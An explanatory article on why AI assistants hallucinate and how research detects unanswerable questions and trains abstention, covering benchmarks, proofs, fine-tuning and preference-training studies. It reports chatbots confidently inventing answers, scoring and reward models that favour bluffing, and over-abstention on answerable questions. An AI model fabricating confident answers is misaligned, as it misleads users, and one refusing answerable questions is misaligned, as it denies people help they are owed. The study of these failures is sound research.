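# When AI assistants answer questions they cannot answer: detecting unfamiliar queries and teaching models to abstain

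## Ways a question can fall outside what an assistant knows

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time. A model can't correctly answer some questions because the fact wasn't in its training data, the question leaves out something essential, or nobody knows the answer. The assistant may then decline to answer, which researchers call abstention, or it may answer anyway. A plausible false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Researchers are working on ways to detect questions and answers that are likely to go wrong, and to train assistants to abstain in those cases.

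Adam Tauman Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues asked various chatbots about his PhD dissertation and got back several titles, all of them wrong, according to Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*. When they asked for his birthday, they got three different dates, also all wrong.

The question "What does PGGB stand for?" poses a different problem because it has more than one right answer. In British film and television, the initials belong to a membership body for production staff, which ScreenSkills describes in *The Production Guild of Great Britain*. In genomics, they stand for the PanGenome Graph Builder, software for representing the variation among many genomes at once, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues presented in *Building pangenome graphs* (2024). An assistant can give both meanings or ask where the person came across the acronym.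 Giving a geneticist only the film guild would be true but unhelpful, and inventing a third name to fit the letters would be a hallucination.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. After "The capital of France is", a pretrained model puts nearly all of its probability on "Paris". After "Adam Kalai's birthday is", it may put nearly all of it on the names of months, with no month much more probable than the others. Whichever month the system picks, the sentence reads as smoothly as the one about Paris. The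 pick is usually partly random, so the same question can produce a different date the next time.

To produce those probabilities, the model computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token at each of its layers. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each list has 2,560 entries. Some detectors read hidden states instead of the reply, because hidden states may contain information about whether a question is answerable that does not appear in the reply.

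A pretrained model only continues text, and instruction tuning turns it into an assistant. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which developers first train the model on example requests and responses, then optimise it on human feedback, and more recently reward it for answers whose correctness a program can check. This training does not guarantee that the model will say "I don't know" when it should, and parts of it can favour guessing.

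### Unfamiliar, out of scope, never learned, unanswerable

"Outside what the assistant knows" covers at least four situations, and a method that catches one of them can be useless against another.

A query is out-of-distribution when it differs statistically from a reference collection, such as the training data or the questions developers used to calibrate a detector. The term is meaningful only relative to a specified collection. If the collection consists of tidy English questions, "wots teh captial of frnace m8" lies far outside it, but a current assistant can still answer it easily.

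Zhang, Xu and Cai (2025), in *Recognizing Limits*, use the term more loosely, applying it to tasks that a text-only model cannot carry out, such as dusting a bookshelf or changing a tyre. These requests are worded in ordinary ways, so a detector that looks for unusual text is unlikely to catch them. Whether a task is feasible also depends on the assistant's tools. Their list includes finding a nearby shop that sells hammers, which an assistant could do with web search and the user's location. The choice of test data can also make a large difference to the results. When GPT-4 rated its confidence that tasks were feasible before attempting them, its ratings ranked a random feasible task above a random infeasible one about 96.5% of the time on tasks it had written itself, but 84.7% of the time on 400 tasks written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

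An out-of-scope query falls outside the job that an operator has given the assistant. For example, someone might ask a railway's ticketing assistant for the boiling point of water. The underlying model can answer, but the railway may still want the assistant to decline. Because the operator decides the scope, testing which questions the model can answer does not show which ones are in scope.

Kalai's birthday is an example of a fact the model never learned. The question is ordinary, and the same question about Albert Einstein is easy. The only difference is that the model has learned Einstein's birthday. A later model may have learned Kalai's, and an assistant with a search tool may find it.

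Other questions have no correct direct answer as they stand. Kirichenko and colleagues group these into six scenarios: nobody knows the answer; the question rests on a false premise; the answer has changed since training; the answer depends on personal viewpoint; the situation described lacks a key detail; or the asker's intent is unclear. "When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, since he won only one. PGGB belongs with unclear intent. Kirichenko and colleagues illustrate a missing detail with a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The calculation is simple, but the owner hasn't given the dog's weight.

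Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that the six scenarios overlap. Models also handle some scenarios better than others. Among the systems they tested, mostly from 2024, the rate of correct abstention ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on a set of medical questions. A model's overall abstention score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions used to test it.

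Most of these labels describe the question and stay the same whichever model receives it. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates that kind of label from the reason a particular model fails. The distinction is useful, but the scenarios do not follow it entirely, because whether an answer has changed "since training" depends on when the model was trained. Experiments can also blur the distinction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) creates questions beyond a model's knowledge by replacing real names with fictional ones, so that "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" The paper counts the second question as a gap in the model's knowledge, but it is equally a question with a false premise, because the novel does not exist. A model has learned no author for an invented book or for a real one too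 obscure to have entered its training data. It can honestly say that it does not know either book, but saying that the book does not exist would be true only of the invented one.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) offers a different account, in which a model that should have abstained has in effect answered a different question from the one the user meant. This fits the dog example well, since a reply that gives a dose answers a question about a dog whose weight the model assumed. It also fits PGGB, where a reply that gives one expansion answers a question about film or about genomics. It seems strained for Kalai's birthday, where a wrong date still answers the question the user asked.

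### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

An assistant can answer an answerable question correctly, answer it incorrectly or abstain. If the question is unanswerable, it can only answer incorrectly or abstain. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built a test around these five outcomes in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*. The test has 2,900 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, including "I don't know / none of the above". In half of the questions, they replaced the correct option with a plausible wrong one, so abstaining became the right choice. They included 900 questions on the scales of Carnatic music, the classical music of South India, because training data contain little on the subject.

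The table shows how GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, did on the Carnatic questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues ran it once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that put heavy pressure on it to decline when unsure. Each percentage is a share of either the answerable or the unanswerable questions. The percentages for wrong answers and for abstentions on answerable questions are calculated from the rates they published.

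| Question | Response | Verdict | Plain prompt | Prompt with heavy pressure to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | Success | 48% | 38% |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | Answering wrongly | 44% | 31% |
| Answerable | Abstention | Over-abstention, if the model could have answered correctly | 8% | 31% |
| Unanswerable | Direct answer | Answering wrongly | 67% | 38% |
| Unanswerable | Abstention | Success | 33% | 62% |

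The stronger prompt reduced one of the two errors in the table, answering wrongly, but increased the other, over-abstention. It nearly doubled correct abstention on the unanswerable questions. On the answerable ones, abstention rose by 23 percentage points, while right answers fell by about 10 points and wrong answers by about 13. If the prompt only turned answers into abstentions, somewhat under half of the new abstentions replaced right answers and the rest replaced wrong ones. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, since a random pick among the four substantive options is right a quarter of the time.

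Whether an abstention that prevents a wrong answer counts against the model depends on how "answerable" is defined. Madhusudhan and colleagues record every abstention on an answerable question as a miss. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), includes a formula that instead counts wrong answers to answerable questions among the cases where the model should have declined. Under the first rule, "answerable" means that an answer exists, while under the second it comes closer to meaning that this model can produce it. Both uses are common, and a system that abstains when it would have been wrong can look too cautious under the first but not under the second.

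OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy can never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer, but that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. This reasoning is sound, but a model that declined every question would also avoid hallucinating, so tests need to include answerable questions too. The evaluation for *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 prompts drawn from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable, so a model that always declined would have failed more than half of them.

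### Abstention and safety refusal

An assistant may say "I can't help with that" because it lacks the answer or because its developers trained it not to give the answer. In the context of hallucination, abstention means declining to give a definite answer for lack of knowledge or evidence. A safety refusal means declining because the request is harmful or forbidden, whether or not the model has the answer. One way to tell them apart is to imagine supplying the missing information. If an assistant abstains because it doesn't know a dog's weight, it has no reason to abstain once the owner states it. An assistant that refuses to explain how to pick the lock on someone's front door should still refuse when given a locksmith's manual.

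Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as abstention if it says "I don't know", states its uncertainty, points out a false premise, or answers only the part of a question that has an answer. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum, with partial abstention in the middle, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." Their definition is also broader because it covers any refusal to answer a query, including safety refusals.

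That breadth suits their purpose, which is to describe every reason an assistant might have for holding back. Their framework looks at the decision from three perspectives: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. For a query *x* and a draft response *y*, the designer of a system supplies three scores between 0 and 1:

- *a*(*x*), the degree to which the query is answerable;
- *c*(*x*, *y*), the model's confidence in the response;
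- *h*, how well the query alone, or the query together with the response, accords with human values.

A refusal function *r*(*x*, *y*) combines them. If any score is 0, *r* is 1 and the system abstains completely. If all the scores are 1, *r* is 0 and the system answers. Otherwise, a rule *M* that the designer chooses, such as a weighted average or a threshold, sets the degree of abstention.

Kalai's birthday should score high on *a* and low on *c*, and a request for help with a burglary may score high on both and 0 on *h*. The choice of *M* matters most when the scores disagree. Suppose the dog question scores 0.1 for answerability, 1 for values, and 0.9 for confidence because the model has filled in a typical weight. The average is 0.67, which might pass a threshold and let a made-up dose through. A rule that takes the lowest score, 0.1, would stop it.

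Some questions don't fit neatly into this scheme. None of the three perspectives covers an operator's choice of subject, so the designer of the ticketing assistant would have to build scope into *a* or add a fourth score. Wen and colleagues place requests for the assistant's own opinions under human values, reasoning that such requests treat the model as a person, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues class subjective questions as unanswerable.

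The three perspectives may also be less separate inside a model than they are in theory. Itai and colleagues compared the hidden states of Qwen3-4B on matched pairs of prompts, only one of which called for abstention. They did this separately for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests. Each comparison gave a direction, a pattern of change in the hidden state that goes with abstaining for that reason. When they shifted the model's hidden states along one direction, its rate of abstention for the other reasons changed as well. Training such a model to admit ignorance more often might therefore also make it refuse more harmless requests, though Qwen3-4B has only four billion parameters and much larger models may behave differently.

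## How training teaches assistants to guess

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, asked in November 2025, answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude said it was an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said that it didn't know.

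Such answers usually come without any sign of doubt. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedging in 75.3% of the wrong answers it collected. The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but hedging was still a poor detector of errors, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. Of 471 answers to questions that lacked a necessary detail, only 27 stated an assumption or noted the missing context.

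Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, before a model has learned to act as an assistant at all.

### Generating true text and recognising it

A model can repeat falsehoods from its training text, but Kalai and colleagues showed that pretraining pushes a model towards hallucination even if every sentence in that text is true. Their argument compares generating text with classifying a given text as valid or as an error. They proved, roughly, that a pretrained model's error rate in generating is at least twice its error rate in classifying (Theorem 1). If nothing in the training text helps to tell true birthdays from false ones, a pretrained model that states birthdays will therefore get many wrong.

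Each text in a finite set of plausible texts belongs either to the valid texts *V* or to the errors *E*. The training text follows a probability distribution *p*, which assigns zero probability to every error. The pretrained model has its own distribution *q*, and its generative error rate, err, is the probability that a text drawn from *q* is an error.

The same model can serve as a classifier. Half of the test texts come from *p*, so they are valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. Call the share of test texts that it misclassifies *m*. Theorem 1 is then:

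err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probabilities that the model and *p* each give to the texts above the threshold.

The proof matches each of the classifier's mistakes with errors that the model generates. If the classifier accepts an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. The error makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there.

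If the classifier rejects valid texts with a total probability of *b* under *p*, those texts make up *b*/2 of the test. Since *p* gives errors no probability, *b* is also the total probability that *p* places below the threshold, and the model's total there must be within δ of *b*. Very little of the model's total can go to valid texts, because there are at most |*V*| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *b* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

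One person's birthday is a good test of the formula. Of the 365 possible dates, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is right about all the false dates but wrong about the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so *m* is 1/2. No date has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

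The inequality holds for a model that always replies "I don't know", but places no constraint on it. The reply is valid, but the training text always states the date, so *p* gives the reply a probability of 0. The model gives it a probability of 1. This makes δ equal to 1 and the right-hand side of the inequality negative.

The main limit on what the theorem implies for assistants is that δ may not stay small after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues have a good reason to expect a small δ at the end of pretraining. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down would fit the training text better, and training would tend to find that adjustment. This reason applies to training that fits a model to text, but developers later train with other objectives. OpenAI pointed out in the preprint that the analysis also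 covers reasoning models and models with search, since it doesn't depend on next-word prediction. The inequality does hold for such systems, but δ could be so large that it gives no useful bound. Kalai and colleagues expect a good assistant to be poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should abstain where its training text states a fact.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 does not specify how large *m* is. Theorem 3 addresses this for arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts, such as birthdays. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked at random, independently of the answers to other questions. A training example gives either that answer or an abstention.

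The bound depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once divided by *N*, the total number of training examples. If 80 of 100 birthday examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 20 each give a different obscure person's, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 20 of the 21 people appear only once. Kalai and colleagues summarise their result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. In the theorem, the singleton rate is a share of training examples rather than people, and the error rate is an average that weights each question by how often it comes up in training.

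With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*ᶜ| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here min|*E*ᶜ| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays, and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It first gives the third term as 6 ln(3*N*/γ)/√*N*, where γ is the permitted chance of failure. Setting γ to 1% makes the numerator 34.2 + 6 ln *N*, which rounds up to the published form.

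With a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) and 100 million training examples, the second term is 2/364, or 0.5 percentage points, and the third is 1.5 points, so the model must err on at least 18.0% of birthday questions. With one million examples, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the bound drops to 7.7%. Below about 330,000 examples, the bound is negative. The bound is therefore close to 20% only for very large training sets.

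The proof relies on the training data containing no information about a birthday they never mention, as if someone had picked the date after training finished. Whatever the model has learned, its classifier can do no better than a coin toss on such a birthday, so it misclassifies half of these cases. Theorem 1 doubles the misclassification rate to get a lower bound on the error rate, which is therefore at least about the probability that a question concerns a fact the model has never seen. Alan Turing found a way to estimate that kind of probability from the share of observations that occur exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

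Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the lower bound. In the case with 100 million training examples, it errs at most 20.1% of the time. The model memorises every birthday in the training data. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model only copies how often writers abstained. Writers abstain when they themselves lack a fact, whether or not the model has learned it.

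*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relationship in simulations. Hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen only once. Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose by giving some training examples extra weight. Doing this to only 312 examples, about 6% of the training data, cut hallucination by half in some cases. So, at least in a small simulation, increasing miscalibration (δ) can reduce hallucination without the model having to abstain.

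Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version covered neither prompts nor abstentions, and despite the title, they warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. *Innovation* (2026) notes that, without a further assumption, the earlier bound also becomes uninformative once the training data are large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from them. Theorem 3 avoids this problem because its correction for sample size shrinks as the data grow.

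### Invented citations need another explanation

Assistants are notorious for citing articles that don't exist, but the singleton rate doesn't explain this well. Authors publicise their work, so a real article tends to appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in the reference lists of other articles. Few citations should therefore be singletons, and when the singleton rate is near zero, Theorem 3 gives no useful bound.

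Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model represents these facts badly, storing them less reliably than a database, which would return the right titles if it were filled from the same training text. Theorem 1 also covers this case, because it applies regardless of why the classifier fails. If even the best model of a given design misclassifies many texts, every calibrated model of that design must generate many errors.

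One example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of..." with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for each and must be wrong at least half the time, however often both sentences appeared in its training data. Modern models have similar trouble counting letters, because they process tokens rather than letters.

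For citations, this explanation is plausible but untested. Kalai and colleagues did not measure how often training data contains the titles that models garble, or test whether a better architecture would recall them.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

Instruction tuning begins with fine-tuning, or further training, on example requests and responses. People or other models write the responses, which can contain facts the model being trained never learned. Several researchers suspected that imitating such responses teaches a model to state things it has no basis for.

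Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples as prompts. A fact counted as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts.

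The model learned the unknown facts slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown facts had barely reduced its accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts, and its accuracy had clearly dropped. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly.

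Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

Accuracy is in percent, and *k* and *u* are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half of the training set is unknown, learning all of it should lower accuracy by about 4 points, which matches the observed fall from 43.0% to 38.8%.

They also replaced the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4% of all questions, and right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%.

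Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how models respond to questions they can't answer. A model that can't work out the answer to a training question can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would guess blindly in this way whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

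The researchers tested the prediction on Meta's Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct options for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D. In another, they were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread and the second model's moved towards B and C. With trivia questions, a model trained on unfamiliar examples labelled "I don't know" gave that answer more often as test questions became harder for it. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned to training examples regardless of familiarity, the model still gave that answer, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

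Later work confirmed the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found but challenges the simplest interpretation of it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on facts the model already knew, but that were not in the training set, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

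Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the model had learned a habit of guessing or had lost facts it had stored. They trained it on the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A habit of guessing should develop either way, since both kinds of place are unfamiliar to the model. But training on a million realistic names lowered its score on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 names, the drop grew steadily larger as the model's hidden states for the invented names more closely resembled those for real cities. This points to interference, in which learning that Bergadena is in Greece also changes what the model has stored about Milan.

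If so, training can avoid most of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the drop from about 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before.

The finding does not contradict Kang and colleagues, because the two experiments measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get that question right. Their test therefore shows why a model loses facts, but not how it has learned to respond to questions it could never answer, which is what Kang and colleagues studied.

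Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that the overall share of new facts matters less than how they are distributed across types of fact. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university. When every fact of one type in the training set was new, the model's accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm if the training set had no known facts of the same type, and mixing in known ones reduced the harm. Training on new facts also reduced the model's attention to the person's name in the question, but adding a small number of known facts at the end of training largely restored it.

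In these experiments, the researchers checked only a short final answer, such as a name or a place. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used a real collection of instructions and long responses. They split each response into separate claims and tested whether the pretrained version of Qwen3-4B could recall each claim by asking it several questions. Then they built three training sets from the same prompts, varying only how many of the factual claims in the responses the model could recall. Each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The table shows the results when the trained models wrote short biographies of 500 people.

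| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies declined | Share of claims supported by evidence, in the rest | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| Half | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| None | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose training answers stayed within its knowledge learned to decline often. This fits the account by Kang and colleagues, because the other two training sets contained many examples in which the right response to an unfamiliar request was a confident answer. Keeping half of the answers within the model's knowledge was almost as bad as keeping none. However, the model that declined most gave far fewer true claims, and on a separate test a closely related model also refused more questions that it should have answered.

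The evidence is less clear for specialised assistants. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared models fine-tuned on scientific publications with the general models they came from. Overall, the scientific models were less factual and assigned lower probabilities to their own words, yet phrased their claims more assertively. Results varied between pairs, and one scientific model with a search tool beat its base on one of the two measures of factual support. In every pair, the scientific model's citations were worse. SciTulu 7B scored 0.013 out of 1 on a measure of whether citations were real and sufficiently numerous, against 0.059 for the model it was built on. The paired models differ in more than whether their training facts were new, so new facts may not explain these results.

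### Preference training favours answers that sound sure

After fine-tuning, developers commonly train an assistant on comparisons between two responses to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer, and the assistant then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer confident answers, the reward model will learn to score those answers higher.

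Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced overconfidence through base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and human preference comparisons. They identified RLHF as a key contributor and found that the people making the comparisons were biased against expressions of uncertainty. The models they studied date from 2023, but newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top scorer on a leading benchmark. They took right and wrong answers and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some.

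A reward model can reasonably score a direct right answer above a hedged right one, but it should score a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one, and any right answer above any wrong one. All five reward models scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. When the right answer was the hedged one, their accuracy in scoring it above a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Training against such a reward model rewards an assistant for dropping its hedges, especially when it is wrong.

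The bias extends to explicit confidence ratings. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to the same responses, and every reward model it tested gave higher rewards to the versions with high scores, though to different degrees.

Preference training also changes the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons directly. For a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*, let *r* be the probability that the model now gives a response, divided by the probability it gave before DPO. The method pushes this quantity towards 1:

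σ(β log(*r*(*w*)/*r*(*l*)))

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The quantity reaches 1 only if the ratio grows without limit, so training keeps widening the gap between the two responses. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the objective rewards that gap regardless of whether the model's probabilities match how often its answers are right.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes pretrained models as typically well calibrated and models after preference training as overconfident, with expected calibration errors of 14% to 20%. This error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a typical case would be a set of answers given with 90% confidence of which 70% to 76% are right. Further fine-tuning reduced the error to between 2% and 7%, so developers can largely undo the effect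 of preference training on calibration.

This loss of calibration is unhealthy because the assistant claims to be surer than it is. Kalai and colleagues expect a different kind of loss from a good assistant, which abstains instead of guessing. Abstaining departs from the training text, which makes δ large, but it doesn't overstate the assistant's certainty.

Preference training can also make a model decline more often. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. It declined 9 of the 500 biographies after fine-tuning and 200 after DPO. The share of supported claims in the biographies it did write rose from 30.7% to 45.7%. Whether preference training encourages guessing or abstaining therefore seems to depend on which responses the comparisons favour.

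### Accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*; abstain: 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of guessing a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. That adds almost nothing to the expected score on one question, but over thousands of questions a model that guesses ends up ahead of one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better choice whatever the model believes about which answers would score. They assume that every question has some answer that earns the point and that abstaining never does, so the result doesn't apply to tests such as AbstentionBench, where abstaining is often the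 right response.

They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors. OpenAI had earlier reported a smaller gap in accuracy, with 24% right for o4-mini and 22% for GPT-5-mini.

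Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks, drawn from mid-2025 leaderboards, score abstentions. The ten included GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention could still score below a hallucination.

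Benchmarks influence training indirectly, by affecting which models, training data and methods developers keep. A method that replaces guesses with abstentions will usually lower the headline score. The influence is more direct if developers use the same scoring as a training reward. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way, giving it 2 points for a right answer and deducting 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, the model guessed at random if it also lost 3 points for abstaining, but abstained if it lost none.

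It is uncertain how much benchmarks contribute to hallucination in released assistants. Kalai and colleagues show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but they do not compare developers who follow such scores with developers who don't. GPT-5-mini is a reason for caution about blaming benchmarks, since OpenAI released it even though it left most of SimpleQA unanswered and had lower accuracy than its predecessor. Some developers have also begun to count errors separately. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, uses a net score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. By that measure, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2, although a model that always abstained would score higher than both, at zero.

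## Turning a confidence score into a decision to answer or decline

Most methods for catching likely errors produce a confidence score, which ranks answers by how likely they are to be right. The score may be the probability the model assigned to its own words, the number of repeated attempts that agree, or semantic entropy, which measures how much the attempts differ in meaning. Wen and colleagues describe the usual rule for acting on the score, which is to decline when it falls below a threshold. Some systems use two thresholds and treat the scores in between separately. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be and how reliable the score is.

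### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and declining earns nothing. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

answer: *p* − *L*(1 − *p*); decline: 0

Answering is better if *p* is greater than *L*(1 − *p*). Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so the system should answer only if

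*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in another common form. The penalty is 1 for an error and *c* for declining, and the system declines if its best answer has a probability of at most 1 − *c*. The two forms are equivalent when *c* = 1/(1 + *L*).

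The threshold is 50% when *L* = 1, 75% when *L* = 3, and 90% when *L* = 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth on average 0.6 points when *L* = 1, 0.2 points when *L* = 3, and −1 point when *L* = 9, so the system should decline only in the last case.

The rule assumes that *p* is the true probability, but a system can only estimate it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Current models have this problem. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions along with scoring rules equivalent to *L* = 3 and *L* = 9. All four scored below zero under both rules, so each would have done better by declining every question.

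### Measuring a score on ten answers

The table lists ten hypothetical answers from most to least confident. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Each row shows the coverage and selective risk if the system answers that question and every question above it.

| Confidence | Verdict | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers as a share of all ten questions |
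|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | Right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.88 | Wrong | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.80 | Right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.72 | Right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 0.55 | Right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 0.35 | Wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.20 | Wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

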